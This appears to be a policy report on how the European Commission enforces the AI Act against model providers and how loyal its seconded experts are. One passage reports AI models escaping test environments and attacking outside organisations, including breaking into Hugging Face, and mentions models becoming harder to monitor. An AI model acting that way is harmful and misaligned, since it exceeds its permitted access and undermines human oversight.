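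In urgent cases, the procedural regulation also lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the company has broken the Act. This also requires a Commission decision. Managers would have less time to check the evidence, so they would probably rely more heavily on the first technical assessment they received.

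### Preliminary findings and hearing

The company adds some safeguards, but the team believes it had already broken the law by releasing the model without proper tests. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The Warsaw lawyer could write much of them and the engineer could write the technical parts, but neither could sign them.

The lawyer might write that the company "did not test" the model's hacking ability, but the company could refute that with a single test report. If she wrote instead that the tests were inadequate, she would need to establish what adequate tests look like. That claim is harder to prove but more likely to hold up. The choice affects which evidence the team needs and how the company will defend itself.

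The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. Its reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. The two SNEs could help assess the reply and recommend changes to the findings.

The company can also ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with the confidential parts removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, but not the Commission's internal documents. These advisers could challenge the engineer's test design if the Commission relied on her results, but would not see the lawyer's memos.

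This makes it easier to detect an SNE who is too strict than one who is too lenient. The company will look for mistakes that hurt it, while a mistake in its favour may stay in an internal memo. The official who leads the team is the main check on that kind of mistake.

### Decision and fine

The maximum fine for the company is 3% of €2 billion, or €60 million. For a provider with yearly sales below €500 million, the limit is €15 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same limits. The higher maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to prohibited AI practices, not to breaches of the rules for GPAI models.

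The Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, for refusing access to a model, or for ignoring a measure the Commission requested. The amount has to reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The lawyer could draft the reasoning and suggest an amount. The fine might be much lower if she described the missing tests as negligence by a few engineers than as a deliberate choice to release the model early.

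A decision to fine the company would probably need the approval of the Commissioners as a body, as fines in EU competition cases do. The Commission's Legal Service would normally review the draft first. An SNE's formal role would be small by then, although some of her assessments might remain in the text. If the Commission decided not to impose a fine, it would have to close the proceedings with a formal decision, which she could also help to draft.

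The company could challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Warsaw lawyer could then appear for the Commission as co-agent, if she was still on secondment.

A seconded national expert (SNE) may well have left by the time the Commission imposes a fine, because she can normally stay for only four years. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and a formal step such as a request for information restarts that period. The total limit is ten years, not counting time in court. In a long case, a colleague would have to take over her part of the work.

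### Trade secrets and confidentiality

By the end of the case, the engineer might know how the company trained its model, where its safeguards fail and which dangerous tasks the model can perform. A competitor would value the training details, and an intelligence service might value all three kinds of information.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including SNEs, to keep such information confidential. Article 7 of the SNE Decision also forbids an SNE to disclose information she receives through her work unless she has authorisation or the information is already public. The rule has no exception for her home employer, so she could not send her agency a test report even if she believed it would help protect her country's networks. The Office would have to share the information through an authorised channel.

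Article 7 lists the ban on disclosure among the duties that apply during the secondment. Under a separate paragraph, the expert still owes loyalty to the EU afterwards and must act with "integrity and discretion" in any new duties. This wording is less precise than the ban, but Article 78 of the AI Act also protects the information, and that protection does not end with the secondment.

Back at her agency, the engineer might design a test for another company's model. She could legitimately use her general testing skills, but not a secret detail of the first company's model, and her new manager might be unable to tell which she had used.

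Under the procedural regulation, if one of the company's outside lawyers or experts takes a job with the company, or with another on the same markets, during the investigation or within three years of its end, both sides must inform the Commission of the terms. The regulation has no equivalent rule for SNEs, who are subject to the more general duties in the SNE Decision.

If an SNE leaked information during her secondment, the Commission could dismiss her at once. After she had gone home, it would have to rely on legal action or on her employer instead.

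### What the Commission has done so far

By 6 December 2026, the only formal steps the Commission had publicly confirmed taking against GPAI providers under the AI Act were requests for information. It had announced no fines, preliminary findings or orders to withdraw a model.

Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes that the first requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information" but were more demanding than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Virkkunen confirmed the first use of the new powers to the news outlet Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies that received the requests, which concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

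Two incidents from the summer then became the main test of the Act. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their models under control. He also warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but this warning was not a formal step.

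The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on such loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the topics included security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

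The Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk described these as additional questions in late November, but they may overlap with the October requests.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Reports of an "investigation" are therefore accurate in the ordinary sense, but the Commission had not announced that it was opening proceedings that could lead to a fine.

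In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its AI tool Grok under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes.

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could depend on whether the AI Act's exemption for research activities covers the two incidents, which both happened during tests. Some lawyers argue that it does. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An SNE with legal training could write the first analysis of this question, and an engineer could help establish whether the models were research versions or close to products already on sale.

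The Commission does not appear to have said publicly who is working on the two cases. There is no public evidence that an SNE drafted any of the questions or is helping to assess the replies.

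## Do seconded experts serve the Commission or the employer that pays them?

The rules require an SNE to serve the Commission alone, and SNEs who answered a 2011 survey generally felt closer to the Commission than to their home governments. But in an earlier Dutch study many SNEs drew on their contacts at home every week, and at least one described giving colleagues there early warning of the Commission's plans. Nobody appears to have published a study of how SNEs behave in enforcement work, whether on AI, online platforms or competition.

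### What an SNE must and must not do

Article 7 of the European Commission's SNE Decision requires SNEs to act only in the interests of the EU. They may not ask for or accept instructions from any government, authority, organisation or person outside the Commission, including the ministries that pay them.

The written confirmations that the expert and her employer give beforehand cover only what they know at the time, so both must tell the Director-General of her department about any later change that could create a conflict of interest. If the Warsaw lawyer's ministry signed a large contract with the American company from the hypothetical case while she was helping to investigate it, she and the ministry would both have to report the contract. The department keeps this correspondence on file and gives DG HR a copy on request.

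Other rules in Article 7 concern the expert's private interests and activities:

- **Personal interests:** She may not deal with a matter in which she has a personal interest that could impair her independence, especially a family or financial one. If such a matter comes up, she must tell her head of unit at once, who can take her off it.
- **Shares:** She may not hold or buy a stake in a company under the Commission's authority if the stake could impair her independence. The rule does not set an amount.
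- **Family:** She must declare her spouse's paid work.
- **Outside work:** She needs permission for any outside activity, paid or unpaid. The department must consult her home employer before it agrees.
- **Publications:** She must tell her head of unit before she publishes anything about the EU's work. If the head of unit does not object within 30 working days, she may go ahead.

The Commission may dismiss an SNE who breaks any of these rules, but it has few milder penalties. The Staff Regulations do not apply to SNEs, and the Commission told the European Ombudsman (2004) that it has no employment relationship with them. As a result, only an SNE's home employer can demote her or hold back her next promotion, whereas the Commission could do either to an official.

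### What happens after she leaves

The duty of integrity and discretion that follows an SNE home also applies when she accepts "certain posts or advantages". Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations places a similar duty on officials, but backs it with a procedure that the SNE Decision lacks:

| | SNE who goes home | Official who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| General duty of integrity and discretion | Yes | Yes |
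| Must tell the Commission about a new job | No | Yes, for two years |
| Commission can forbid the job or set conditions | No | Yes, if the job relates to recent work and could conflict with the Commission's interests |

The Commission used this procedure when an official in its competition department moved to a law firm in early 2022. It barred him from working, directly or indirectly, on any case he had been responsible for or any directly related case. It gave him a list of these cases and updated it after he left. The European Ombudsman examined the move and found that the Commission had assessed it robustly.

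According to the European Ombudsman's inspection report, the Commission said during that inquiry that the duty of integrity has no end date and by itself rules out work on the official's old cases, including appeals in the EU courts. The SNE Decision uses much the same words, so the Commission could argue that a former SNE must also stay away from her old cases.

That would be awkward for some employers that lend experts. If the Warsaw lawyer later joined Poland's market surveillance authority, she might have to deal with the same American company every month. With a case list, she and her new manager would at least know which matters to avoid. The SNE Decision does not require one, and the Commission does not appear to have said whether it gives SNEs such lists.

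The rules for officials have critics too, including the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Its *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020) found that the Commission refused only one in 200 requests from staff who were on leave or had recently left. The group also complained that nobody checked whether former staff kept to the rules. One official had just left the Commission to lead Facebook's EU lobbying team.

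The Commission can approve a job with conditions, as it did with the law firm, so a low refusal rate does not prove that it lets everyone move without restriction. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission responded to concerns* (2025) summarises another case, in which a complainant objected to a staff member's move to a multinational company and the Ombudsman found no maladministration. Even a lenient procedure leaves a record that someone can later examine, and no such record exists for a former SNE.

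If an SNE returns to her old ministry, reporting the job would add little, since the Commission already knows where she is going. Reporting would matter more if she went home for a month and then joined an AI company, because the Commission might otherwise never hear about it. Without a report, the Commission would have to rely on the general duty of integrity, the AI Act's secrecy rule and whatever ethics rules apply in her own country.

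Those national rules vary between member states. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman reported on the boards of EU agencies, most of whose members come from national authorities and remain subject to their own countries' differing ethics rules. Two SNEs who had worked on the same AI case could likewise face different restrictions after returning to different countries.

Contract agents raise the opposite problem, because most have no job to return to. The European Ombudsman has observed that the Commission's growing use of contract staff makes moves between the public and private sectors harder to manage. Brussels law firms and public affairs companies are keen to recruit former staff.

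### Where the safeguards are weak

The written confirmation before a secondment depends on the honesty and judgement of the expert, who wants the post, and the ministry, which may want someone in the AI Office. The SNE Decision also makes the Commission department responsible for preventing conflicts of interest, but does not say that the department must investigate the employer's links with AI companies.

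The Ombudsman has criticised this kind of reliance on self-assessment in other Commission procedures. In 2017 Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, examined how the Commission appoints special advisers, who often keep outside jobs. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017) reported that she wanted the Commission to "establish its own view" of possible conflicts of interest rather than accept the adviser's.

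A later inquiry by the European Ombudsman looked at the outside experts who assess proposals for the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research. The Ombudsman found that the Commission relied largely on what candidates told it and checked public information only to a limited extent. Neither inquiry covered SNEs, but the confirmation that SNEs sign has the same weakness.

A conflict may also go unreported because the employer doesn't regard it as one. A ministry that wants its country's AI industry to do well could honestly confirm that it sees no obstacle to lending an official. The rule on personal interests might not help, because the interest is the ministry's, not the official's. The official's hope of promotion at home is arguably a personal interest, but if that counted, almost every SNE would have to withdraw from any case their employer cared about.

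Article 7 forbids the expert to take instructions but does not forbid the employer to give them. Suppose a Polish ministry has seconded a lawyer, and an official in Warsaw calls her to suggest that a case against a Polish company is a waste of time. She must ignore the suggestion, but the ministry could then recall her.

She might also say nothing about the call, because reporting it could harm her career. The Decision requires her to report circumstances that could create a conflict, but doesn't protect her from her employer if she does.

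The European Court of Auditors cites the principle that an independent civil service needs staff with stable jobs and protection against wrongful dismissal. A seconded expert's permanent post at home may give her that stability, but the rules are meant to keep the employer that provides it from influencing her work.

SNEs may legally stay in ordinary contact with their employers, and this contact is part of the purpose of secondment. The preamble to the SNE Decision encourages national administrations and the Commission to exchange experience. EFTA, whose members also lend experts, presents secondment as a chance for employers to train staff in policy areas that matter to the employer, and it publishes its experts' contact details. An SNE may explain to former colleagues how EU law works but may not disclose what is in a case file. Some remarks are harder to classify, such as a hint that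 an issue is "getting attention" in Brussels.

### What the Ombudsman and the auditors found about SNEs

The Ombudsman's cases about SNEs mostly concern how the Commission treated them, not whom they served. In 2003 two SNEs complained to him, and he found that the rules gave them no formal way to challenge a decision. The Commission settled disputes informally and had no record of their number. In 2004 it agreed to create a complaints procedure, which the current SNE Decision includes.

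Jacob Söderman, an earlier European Ombudsman, found that the Commission discriminated against women by refusing to let SNEs work part-time. In another case, a candidate complained to the Ombudsman about the selection for a vacancy that the Commission's internal market department had advertised in September 2001. An SNE at the EU's research council agency also objected that she received only 25% of an allowance. The Ombudsman sided with the agency because the SNE had lived in Brussels before her secondment.

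The Greek lawyer's complaint about the end of private-sector secondments came closest to the question of outside influence, but he never became an SNE.

These cases do not rule out that SNEs have favoured their employers, because the Ombudsman depends mainly on complaints. An SNE who feels underpaid can complain, but a company that benefits from a lenient assessment has no reason to, and its competitors are unlikely to find out.

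In its 2024 audit of EU staffing, the Court of Auditors found SNEs useful for filling short-term gaps in expertise and for cooperation with national administrations in sensitive fields, provided they pass on their knowledge before they leave. The auditors warned that a very high share of SNEs could disrupt work when they leave.

The auditors described how the Commission had used SNEs to staff two new departments quickly, one for defence industry and space and one for health emergencies. At the start of 2023, SNEs made up at least a tenth of the staff in each. The AI Office was in a similar position in 2024. The auditors did not test whether SNEs in any department had followed the loyalty rules.

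### Bridge-builders or bridgeheads?

The most detailed study of SNEs' daily work comes from the Netherlands. In *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels?*, a chapter in *The New Eurocrats* (2008), Suvarierol and van den Berg asked whether Dutch SNEs connected the Dutch administration with the Commission's or acted as outposts of their own government inside the Commission.

The researchers surveyed 90 people. Of the 62 Dutch SNEs then at the Commission, 46 replied. They also reached 51 of 91 former SNEs, most of whom had been in Brussels between 2001 and 2005, and 44 of them replied. In early 2006 they interviewed eight current and 20 former SNEs at length.

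The survey asked how often SNEs had work-related contact with various groups. These are the median answers:

| Contact | Current SNEs | Former SNEs, recalling their secondment |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues in other Commission departments | Weekly | Weekly |
| SNEs from other countries | Weekly | Weekly |
| Dutch national administration, same policy field | Weekly | Monthly |
| Dutch permanent representation | Monthly | Monthly |
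| Dutch private sector | Monthly | Monthly |
| Dutch universities and research institutes | Yearly | Yearly |
| Dutch non-governmental organisations | Never | Yearly |

Of the current SNEs, 53.3% used their old Dutch network once a week, and the same share sent written information to their home organisation every month. The survey did not record what the information was, so it may have included public documents as well as internal ones.

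Five of the eight current SNEs interviewed, and about half of the former ones, said that people at home fairly often used them as an "EU helpdesk". They compared their role to an antenna, an ambassador and even an infiltrator.

Two of the study's terms help explain how a government can benefit. "Signalling" means passing concerns and information between the Commission and the government at an early stage. "Frontloading" means getting a national view into a proposal before it is published, for example by placing an expert in the right unit. An SNE from the Dutch agriculture ministry who worked on plant and animal health barriers to trade said this was a strategic position for a country that exports so much food.

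The Dutch SNEs said they received no instructions from The Hague. One thought that Britain sent its SNEs position papers and that France also kept in touch with its own, but this was an outsider's impression. Several Dutch SNEs considered instructions unnecessary because they would approach a problem in a Dutch way anyway. They had been trained in Dutch ministries and tended to use solutions they knew.

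One current SNE said the Commission was the boss, but expected to return to a career at home and was therefore careful about criticising the Netherlands. But the same expert had noticed that an SNE who sounded too much like a Dutch representative lost authority in the Commission.

Suvarierol and van den Berg concluded that SNEs were bridge-builders and that their contacts did not amount to direct national influence. The Commission wanted to know what member states would accept, and several managers could change an SNE's draft before it became a proposal. Their conclusion is persuasive for most of the contacts in the study, but it fits less well with the account of one former SNE, who said early notice let colleagues at home prepare amendments, alliances or "sabotage strategies". An SNE who gave such notice from unpublished documents today would break the secrecy rule in Article 7.

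### Does a secondment help an expert's career?

An employer's power over an SNE's future matters most if the SNE wants to return and expects a reward. Both conditions were weak for many of the Dutch experts. About half of the former SNEs felt that their employer had taken too little interest in their work, and "out of sight, out of mind" was a common complaint.

When the researchers contacted them, 27 of 43 former SNEs (63%) worked for the organisation that had lent them. Four had moved to the private sector and three to international bodies, including the Commission. Among the former SNEs whose ranks the study compared, 57% were still at the rank they had held before the secondment, 29% had risen by one rank and 11% by two. The researchers had no comparison group of civil servants who had not been seconded, so they could not tell whether the secondment had slowed these careers.

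The ministry of agriculture did better. Seven of its eight former SNEs still worked there, and interviewees said it had a more consistent policy for bringing them back.

Poor career prospects at home could make SNEs more independent, because they have less to gain from pleasing the ministry. They could also make SNEs look for jobs elsewhere, in some cases in industry. A ministry that plans its experts' return carefully gets more from their knowledge, but it also gives them a stronger reason to please it.

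Contacts with the Commission also faded after the secondment. Only 27.5% of the former SNEs used their Commission network once a month in their new job, 25% used it once a year and 17.5% never did. This suggests that the lending employer's access to the Commission often weakens quickly, even when the expert comes back.

### Larger surveys of loyalty

Jarle Trondal, a Norwegian professor of public administration, had been studying SNEs before the Dutch project began, and the Dutch researchers adapted his questions. His early respondents were mainly Swedes and Norwegians. His paper *Is the European Commission a hothouse for supranationalism?* used surveys and interviews to test an old theory that people who work for the EU gradually transfer their loyalty to it.

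*Tensions of Governance in the European Commission* (2007) drew on surveys of and interviews with current and former SNEs. It distinguished four influences on their decisions: their Commission department, their professional expertise, the EU as a whole and their home government. The first three were important, and the home government mattered much less. But secondment hardly ever created a lasting loyalty to the EU.

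For the AI Office, this would mean that an engineer might judge a model mainly as an engineer, while a lawyer might judge it mainly as a member of her unit. The Commission also cannot count on seconded experts' loyalty after their secondments end, when the rules are weakest.

In the largest survey, Trondal, Murdoch and Geys invited all 1,098 SNEs then at the Commission to complete an online questionnaire between January and April 2011. *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (2015) reports that about 400, or 36%, did so.

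The survey measured loyalty with two pairs of questions. In the first pair, SNEs rated how far they felt they acted as representatives of the Commission in their daily work, and how far they felt they represented their country's government. In the second, they rated how much weight they gave to the interests of each when they put forward a proposal. The score for each pair was the answer about the Commission minus the answer about the home country, so a positive score meant a stronger attachment to the Commission. On both measures, SNEs were more likely to have a positive score than a negative one.

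Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, in *On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors*, also looked for signs that experts who planned to go home were less independent, but found only weak support for this. How the Commission treated experts seemed to matter more. Those who felt on an equal footing with permanent staff acted more in line with the Commission's expectations.

SNEs from federal states reported weaker attachment both to their country and to the Commission. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission*, tentatively suggest that some of these experts may be loyal to a region instead. Germany, a federal state, is one of the largest suppliers of SNEs. An expert from a Bavarian ministry might feel little pressure from the federal government but a good deal from the Bavarian government, and the survey's questions about the national government would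 miss this.

### How far to trust the answers

Each score is the difference between two loyalties, so it does not show how strong either is. If the survey used a scale from one to five, an SNE who chose five for the Commission and four for her government would score plus one, as would a colleague who chose two and one. Both would appear equally independent, even though the first feels strongly that she represents her government.

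SNEs also had a reason to say they put the EU first, because the rules require them to act only in its interests and anyone who reported putting their home country first would be admitting to a breach of duty. About 700 of the 1,098 SNEs did not answer, and those with divided loyalties may have been less willing to take part. The replies alone don't show how large these effects were.

Even an honest respondent would not notice some influences. A Dutch SNE who solves problems in a Dutch way may sincerely believe that this is best for Europe. Researchers could detect this influence only by comparing the SNE's work with that of colleagues from other countries, which none of these studies did.

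Answers about contacts are more reliable, since an SNE has little reason to hide an ordinary phone call to a former colleague. But the former SNEs in the Dutch study had to remember events from several years earlier, which may partly explain why they reported less contact than the current ones. The frequency of contact is also a poor measure of harm, because weekly calls may be harmless and a single call about a confidential case could do serious damage.

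The Dutch and Commission-wide results are compatible, because an expert can feel that she works for the Commission and still answer her ministry's questions every week. The surveys are therefore good evidence that most SNEs did not see themselves as agents of their governments, but much weaker evidence about whether governments benefited from seconding them.

### Do the results apply to enforcement?

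Most SNEs in the Dutch study had policy-making posts, where sharing information with a national government is often useful. A Dutch SNE who asked the Dutch government how a draft directive would work in practice might improve the draft. Other governments and the European Parliament would then debate the draft and could challenge it if it favoured the Netherlands.

In an investigation, though, if the Warsaw lawyer told her ministry that a Polish company was about to receive preliminary findings, the company might hear of it in time to prepare its defence or lobby against the case. No other government could correct the result. A directive affects whole industries, but a single case can decide the fate of one company that a ministry wants to protect, and in 2011 no member state had a company like Mistral to protect.

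Other features of enforcement may make SNEs more independent. Case teams have to support their conclusions with evidence, and an engineer who ran a poor test would risk her reputation among specialists. Her employer may also be a technical agency rather than a ministry with an industrial policy. In the Dutch study, 76% of respondents came from policy departments and 24% from executive agencies, so the results are weaker evidence about people from agencies.

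The finding about equal treatment could support either answer. SNEs in a small, mixed case team may quickly feel like full members. But they cannot sign decisions, manage staff or stay permanently, and these differences may remind them that they belong elsewhere.

Direct evidence from enforcement departments is scarce. The Commission's competition department, which investigates cartels and state aid, supplied nine of the 90 respondents in the Dutch study, more than any other department. The Dutch competition authority had lent three of the respondents. The study does not report the competition experts' answers separately, and nine people would be too few for firm conclusions anyway.

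The closest parallel to the AI Office is the team in DG CONNECT that enforces the Digital Services Act against large online platforms. In a notice with a deadline of 19 December 2025, the European Commission sought SNEs to join its case teams and possibly take part in inspections of the companies. The notice refers candidates to the SNE Decision's rules on confidentiality, loyalty and conflicts of interest, and mentions no stricter rules for investigators.

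The Commission was still recruiting SNEs in July 2026, when its vacancy list included 24-month secondments in platform enforcement and in the competition department, all due to start in the last quarter of the year (European Commission, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have published how many SNEs work on platform cases, how often they declare a conflict of interest or whether it has ever removed an SNE from a case.

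## Do governments, universities or industry shape enforcement through secondment?

There is no public evidence that a government, university or company has changed the course of an AI Office case by lending the Commission an expert, but the evidence is too thin to rule this out. Only one person in the Office is publicly known to be an SNE, and the name of his home employer is not public.

Outsiders have helped shape at least one enforcement step through the AI Act's scientific panel, rather than through secondment. In autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

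To show influence through secondment, you would need to know which employer seconded the expert and which cases she worked on. You would also need some sign that her work favoured that employer, such as a draft that became milder after her employer contacted her. For the AI Office, even the names of the seconding employers are unavailable.

### National administrations

A government that wants to protect a domestic AI company has good reason to try secondment. It can choose which candidates to put forward, and the expert the Commission accepts may write the first assessment of a complaint. That expert knows her ministry can recall her or hold back her next promotion, so it could influence her without giving instructions, and neither side would have to break a rule.

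France is the obvious country to examine because Mistral is based there. There would be stronger evidence of influence if the economy ministry had lent the Office a lawyer who then worked on Mistral's compliance, or had recalled her after she recommended tough measures. The presence of a French official in the Office would prove little by itself.

No source names a ministry or regulator that has lent an expert to the Office, and none shows whether France has sent anyone.

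Luca Massarelli, the one confirmed SNE, lists a background in national cyber defence in his European Internet Forum profile, so it is plausible that a public body seconded him. The Office's first requests for information covered cybersecurity, his field, among other topics, but nothing on record connects him to a particular case.

Searches in English, Italian and Spanish found no other confirmed SNE in the Office, but one could be mentioned in French or German sources, such as a French ministry's newsletter or a German official's online profile.

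About 14% of the Commission's SNEs are French. If the Commission filled all 20 posts from its 2024 call, and each was as likely to go to a French citizen as SNE posts elsewhere, roughly three of the experts would be French, and there would be about a 5% chance that none were. If it filled only five posts, that chance would be 47%. The rule on geographical balance could change these odds.

A French expert would have had few known opportunities to protect Mistral so far. The Commission has publicly named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of formal requests, although Mistral may have been among the unnamed providers that received the first requests in August.

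The two American cases could still matter to the French government. If the Commission decides that the AI Act's research exemption does not cover incidents during tests, the same interpretation will apply to Mistral. A ministry might therefore want a lenient reading even in a case against a foreign competitor. It might equally want the Commission to be strict with that competitor, so a lender's preferred outcome cannot be inferred from its nationality alone.

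Kroet reported that Denmark, Finland and Sweden pressed the Commission about the Office's staffing. They wanted a stronger Office, but none of them has a model developer as prominent as France's Mistral, so their position is weak evidence of what France wants.

### Universities and research bodies

Few people can test an advanced AI model well, so a single university laboratory could have a large effect on the Office's methods. For example, a laboratory might lend the Office a researcher to help decide what counts as an adequate test of a model's hacking ability. She might sincerely recommend the test her own group developed. If the Office adopted it, the laboratory would gain prestige and perhaps later contracts. If an AI company also funded the laboratory, the company might already know the test's weak points.

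Good evidence of this would include the laboratory's name, a list of its funders and a record of who proposed the test. Adoption of the test alone would not be enough, since the laboratory's method might be the best available.

The same searches found no public statement by a university or public research institute that it had lent the Office an expert. Massarelli has also worked in academic research, so his home employer could be a university, but his profile does not make this clear.

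Sabrina Küspert's biography at the Bennett School is also inconclusive about her earlier secondment. It lists research at Oxford, a fellowship at the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and a job at Boston Consulting Group, but does not identify any of these organisations as the one that seconded her.

Academics have come to the Office by routes other than secondment. Jan Brauner, the AI Safety unit's first staff member, was a researcher at Oxford and the research organisation RAND, according to Transformer. It describes him as a recruit and does not mention secondment. Alessandro Abate, the Lead Scientific Adviser, also comes from Oxford. Most members of the scientific panel are academics who keep their university posts while they advise the Office.

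The panel's disclosure rules are much stricter than those for SNEs. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to declare any support, including grants, sponsorship and help in kind, that they or their research institutions had received in the past five years from organisations with an interest in the panel's work. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints.

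The SNE Decision does not require a seconded expert from the same laboratory to list the laboratory's funders or publish anything, even though she might work on a case every day while a panel member might see only a few of the documents. If corporate money in universities is a risk to enforcement, the rules protect least against it when academics have the most access.

### Companies and industry bodies

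A company with its own engineer in the AI Office could learn how its competitors build and protect their models, and how the Office planned to investigate it. The employer test normally prevents this, but a company could still place an engineer through an exception from the Commissioner responsible for personnel, or through a university post that the company pays for.

One of the Commissioner's reports could provide direct evidence of an exception. An SNE's profile that named a company as her current employer would also be strong evidence. For a company-funded researcher, you would need the university's contract with the company.

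No public source shows that a company or trade association has lent an SNE to the AI Office. Simon Möller, who came from Google, is almost certainly a Commission employee.

People have complained about industry influence on the Commission for years, but mostly not about secondment to the AI Office. ALTER-EU's 2008 campaign was about companies that seconded staff to the Commission under the old rules, long before the AI Office existed. Corporate Europe Observatory's criticism of the official who went to Facebook was about staff who leave the Commission.

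In June 2026, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and 40 other MEPs questioned the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its Special Envoy for Industrial AI, a role meant to get more industries to use the technology. They asked the Commission to publish his mandate, his declaration of interests and its assessment of possible conflicts, and to explain how it would prevent "undue influence by one industrial actor", according to Newswav's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*.

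The envoy presented his work to the member states' AI Board that November, so he has a way to make his views heard. But the Commission chose him itself, and his published tasks do not include enforcement. The MEPs' concerns may therefore be justified without being evidence about SNEs.

The searches for SNEs did not cover Corporate Europe Observatory's publications on AI, so the lack of a known complaint from the group about a secondment to the Office is weak evidence that it made none.

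A company also has easier ways to influence a case. When the Office investigates a company, the company supplies most of the facts, can offer commitments and may persuade the Office in an informal dialogue to go no further. An SNE on its payroll would need the support of a Commissioner and a government, and would cause a scandal if discovered. An industry secondment is therefore unlikely, though a company might still want one as a source of information about its competitors.

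### Where the known staff came from

Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that the Office had filled all but two of its management posts by mid-June 2024. Lucilla Sioli and Kilian Gross, who took over the Office and its regulation unit, had already worked on AI policy for the Commission. The table combines them with the other staff whose backgrounds are public:

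| Person | Role in the Office | Earlier work | On secondment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucilla Sioli | Head of the Office | European Commission | No |
| Kilian Gross | First head of the regulation unit | European Commission | No |
| Alessandro Abate | Lead Scientific Adviser | University of Oxford | No sign of it |
| Jan Brauner | AI Safety unit | Oxford and RAND | No sign of it |
| Simon Möller | AI Safety unit | Google | Almost certainly not |
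| Friederike Grosse-Holz | AI Safety unit | Britain's AI Security Institute | No sign of it |
| Sabrina Küspert | Policy officer | Think tank, consultancy, Commission | Earlier, lender unknown |
| Luca Massarelli | Technology specialist | Academic research, national cyber defence | Yes, lender unknown |

One SNE among eight people is not enough to estimate the share of SNEs in the Office. Journalists write about recruits from Google and Oxford because those names interest readers, and official pages mostly introduce managers, so a lawyer seconded from a ministry in Lisbon or Vilnius would probably appear in neither.

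The table is more useful for showing who takes decisions. The two managers on the list came from within the Commission, and the SNE Decision bars SNEs from posts like theirs. Any employer that seconds an expert would have to influence decisions through a career official, who could reject the expert's advice.

### Other routes into enforcement

Each group can also try to influence the Office without lending it anyone:

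| Route | Who chooses the people | Access to case files | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Commission, from applications that governments forward | Yes, for assigned cases | None |
| Job at the Commission | Commission | Yes, for assigned cases | None |
| AI Board | Member states | No general access known | On the Board's own business |
| Scientific panel | Commission, after an open call | Some documents, for up to three members per task | On alerts and requests for information |
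| Advisory Forum | Commission | None known | On the Forum's own business |
| Outside evaluation | Commission | The model and material needed to test it | None |

The Commission alone decides whether to fine a provider of a GPAI model, and none of these routes includes a vote on that decision. Lawfare contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. In a privacy case, a company may face the regulator of a country that wants to keep the company there. Governments have no such direct control over model providers under the AI Act, which gives them more reason to seek influence inside the Commission.

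### The AI Board

Governments can openly put forward their views through their representatives on the AI Board, whereas an SNE may not act for her government.

The Board learns of some cases early because the AI Office must consult it before an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also requires the Office to inform the Board before using its powers in response to an alert from the scientific panel. A government could therefore argue against an evaluation without having anyone on the case team, but it could not stop the evaluation, because the Office only has to consult the Board.

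Governments also choose who attends the Board's specialist groups. In a July 2025 letter, Gross asked them to nominate people for two new groups, one for market surveillance authorities and the other for the authorities that approve testing bodies (European Commission, *Member States' nominations for 'Phase III' AI Board sub-groups*, 2025). Each country could send one technical representative and a substitute to each group.

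These representatives keep their national jobs and can pass on what they learn, as far as confidentiality allows. But the groups deal mainly with AI systems, so the representatives probably learn little from them about a case against OpenAI over one of its models.

For AI systems, the Office can appoint staff from national authorities as experts or auditors. This could give governments much of the access they would get from a secondment, without the procedure that the SNE Decision requires.

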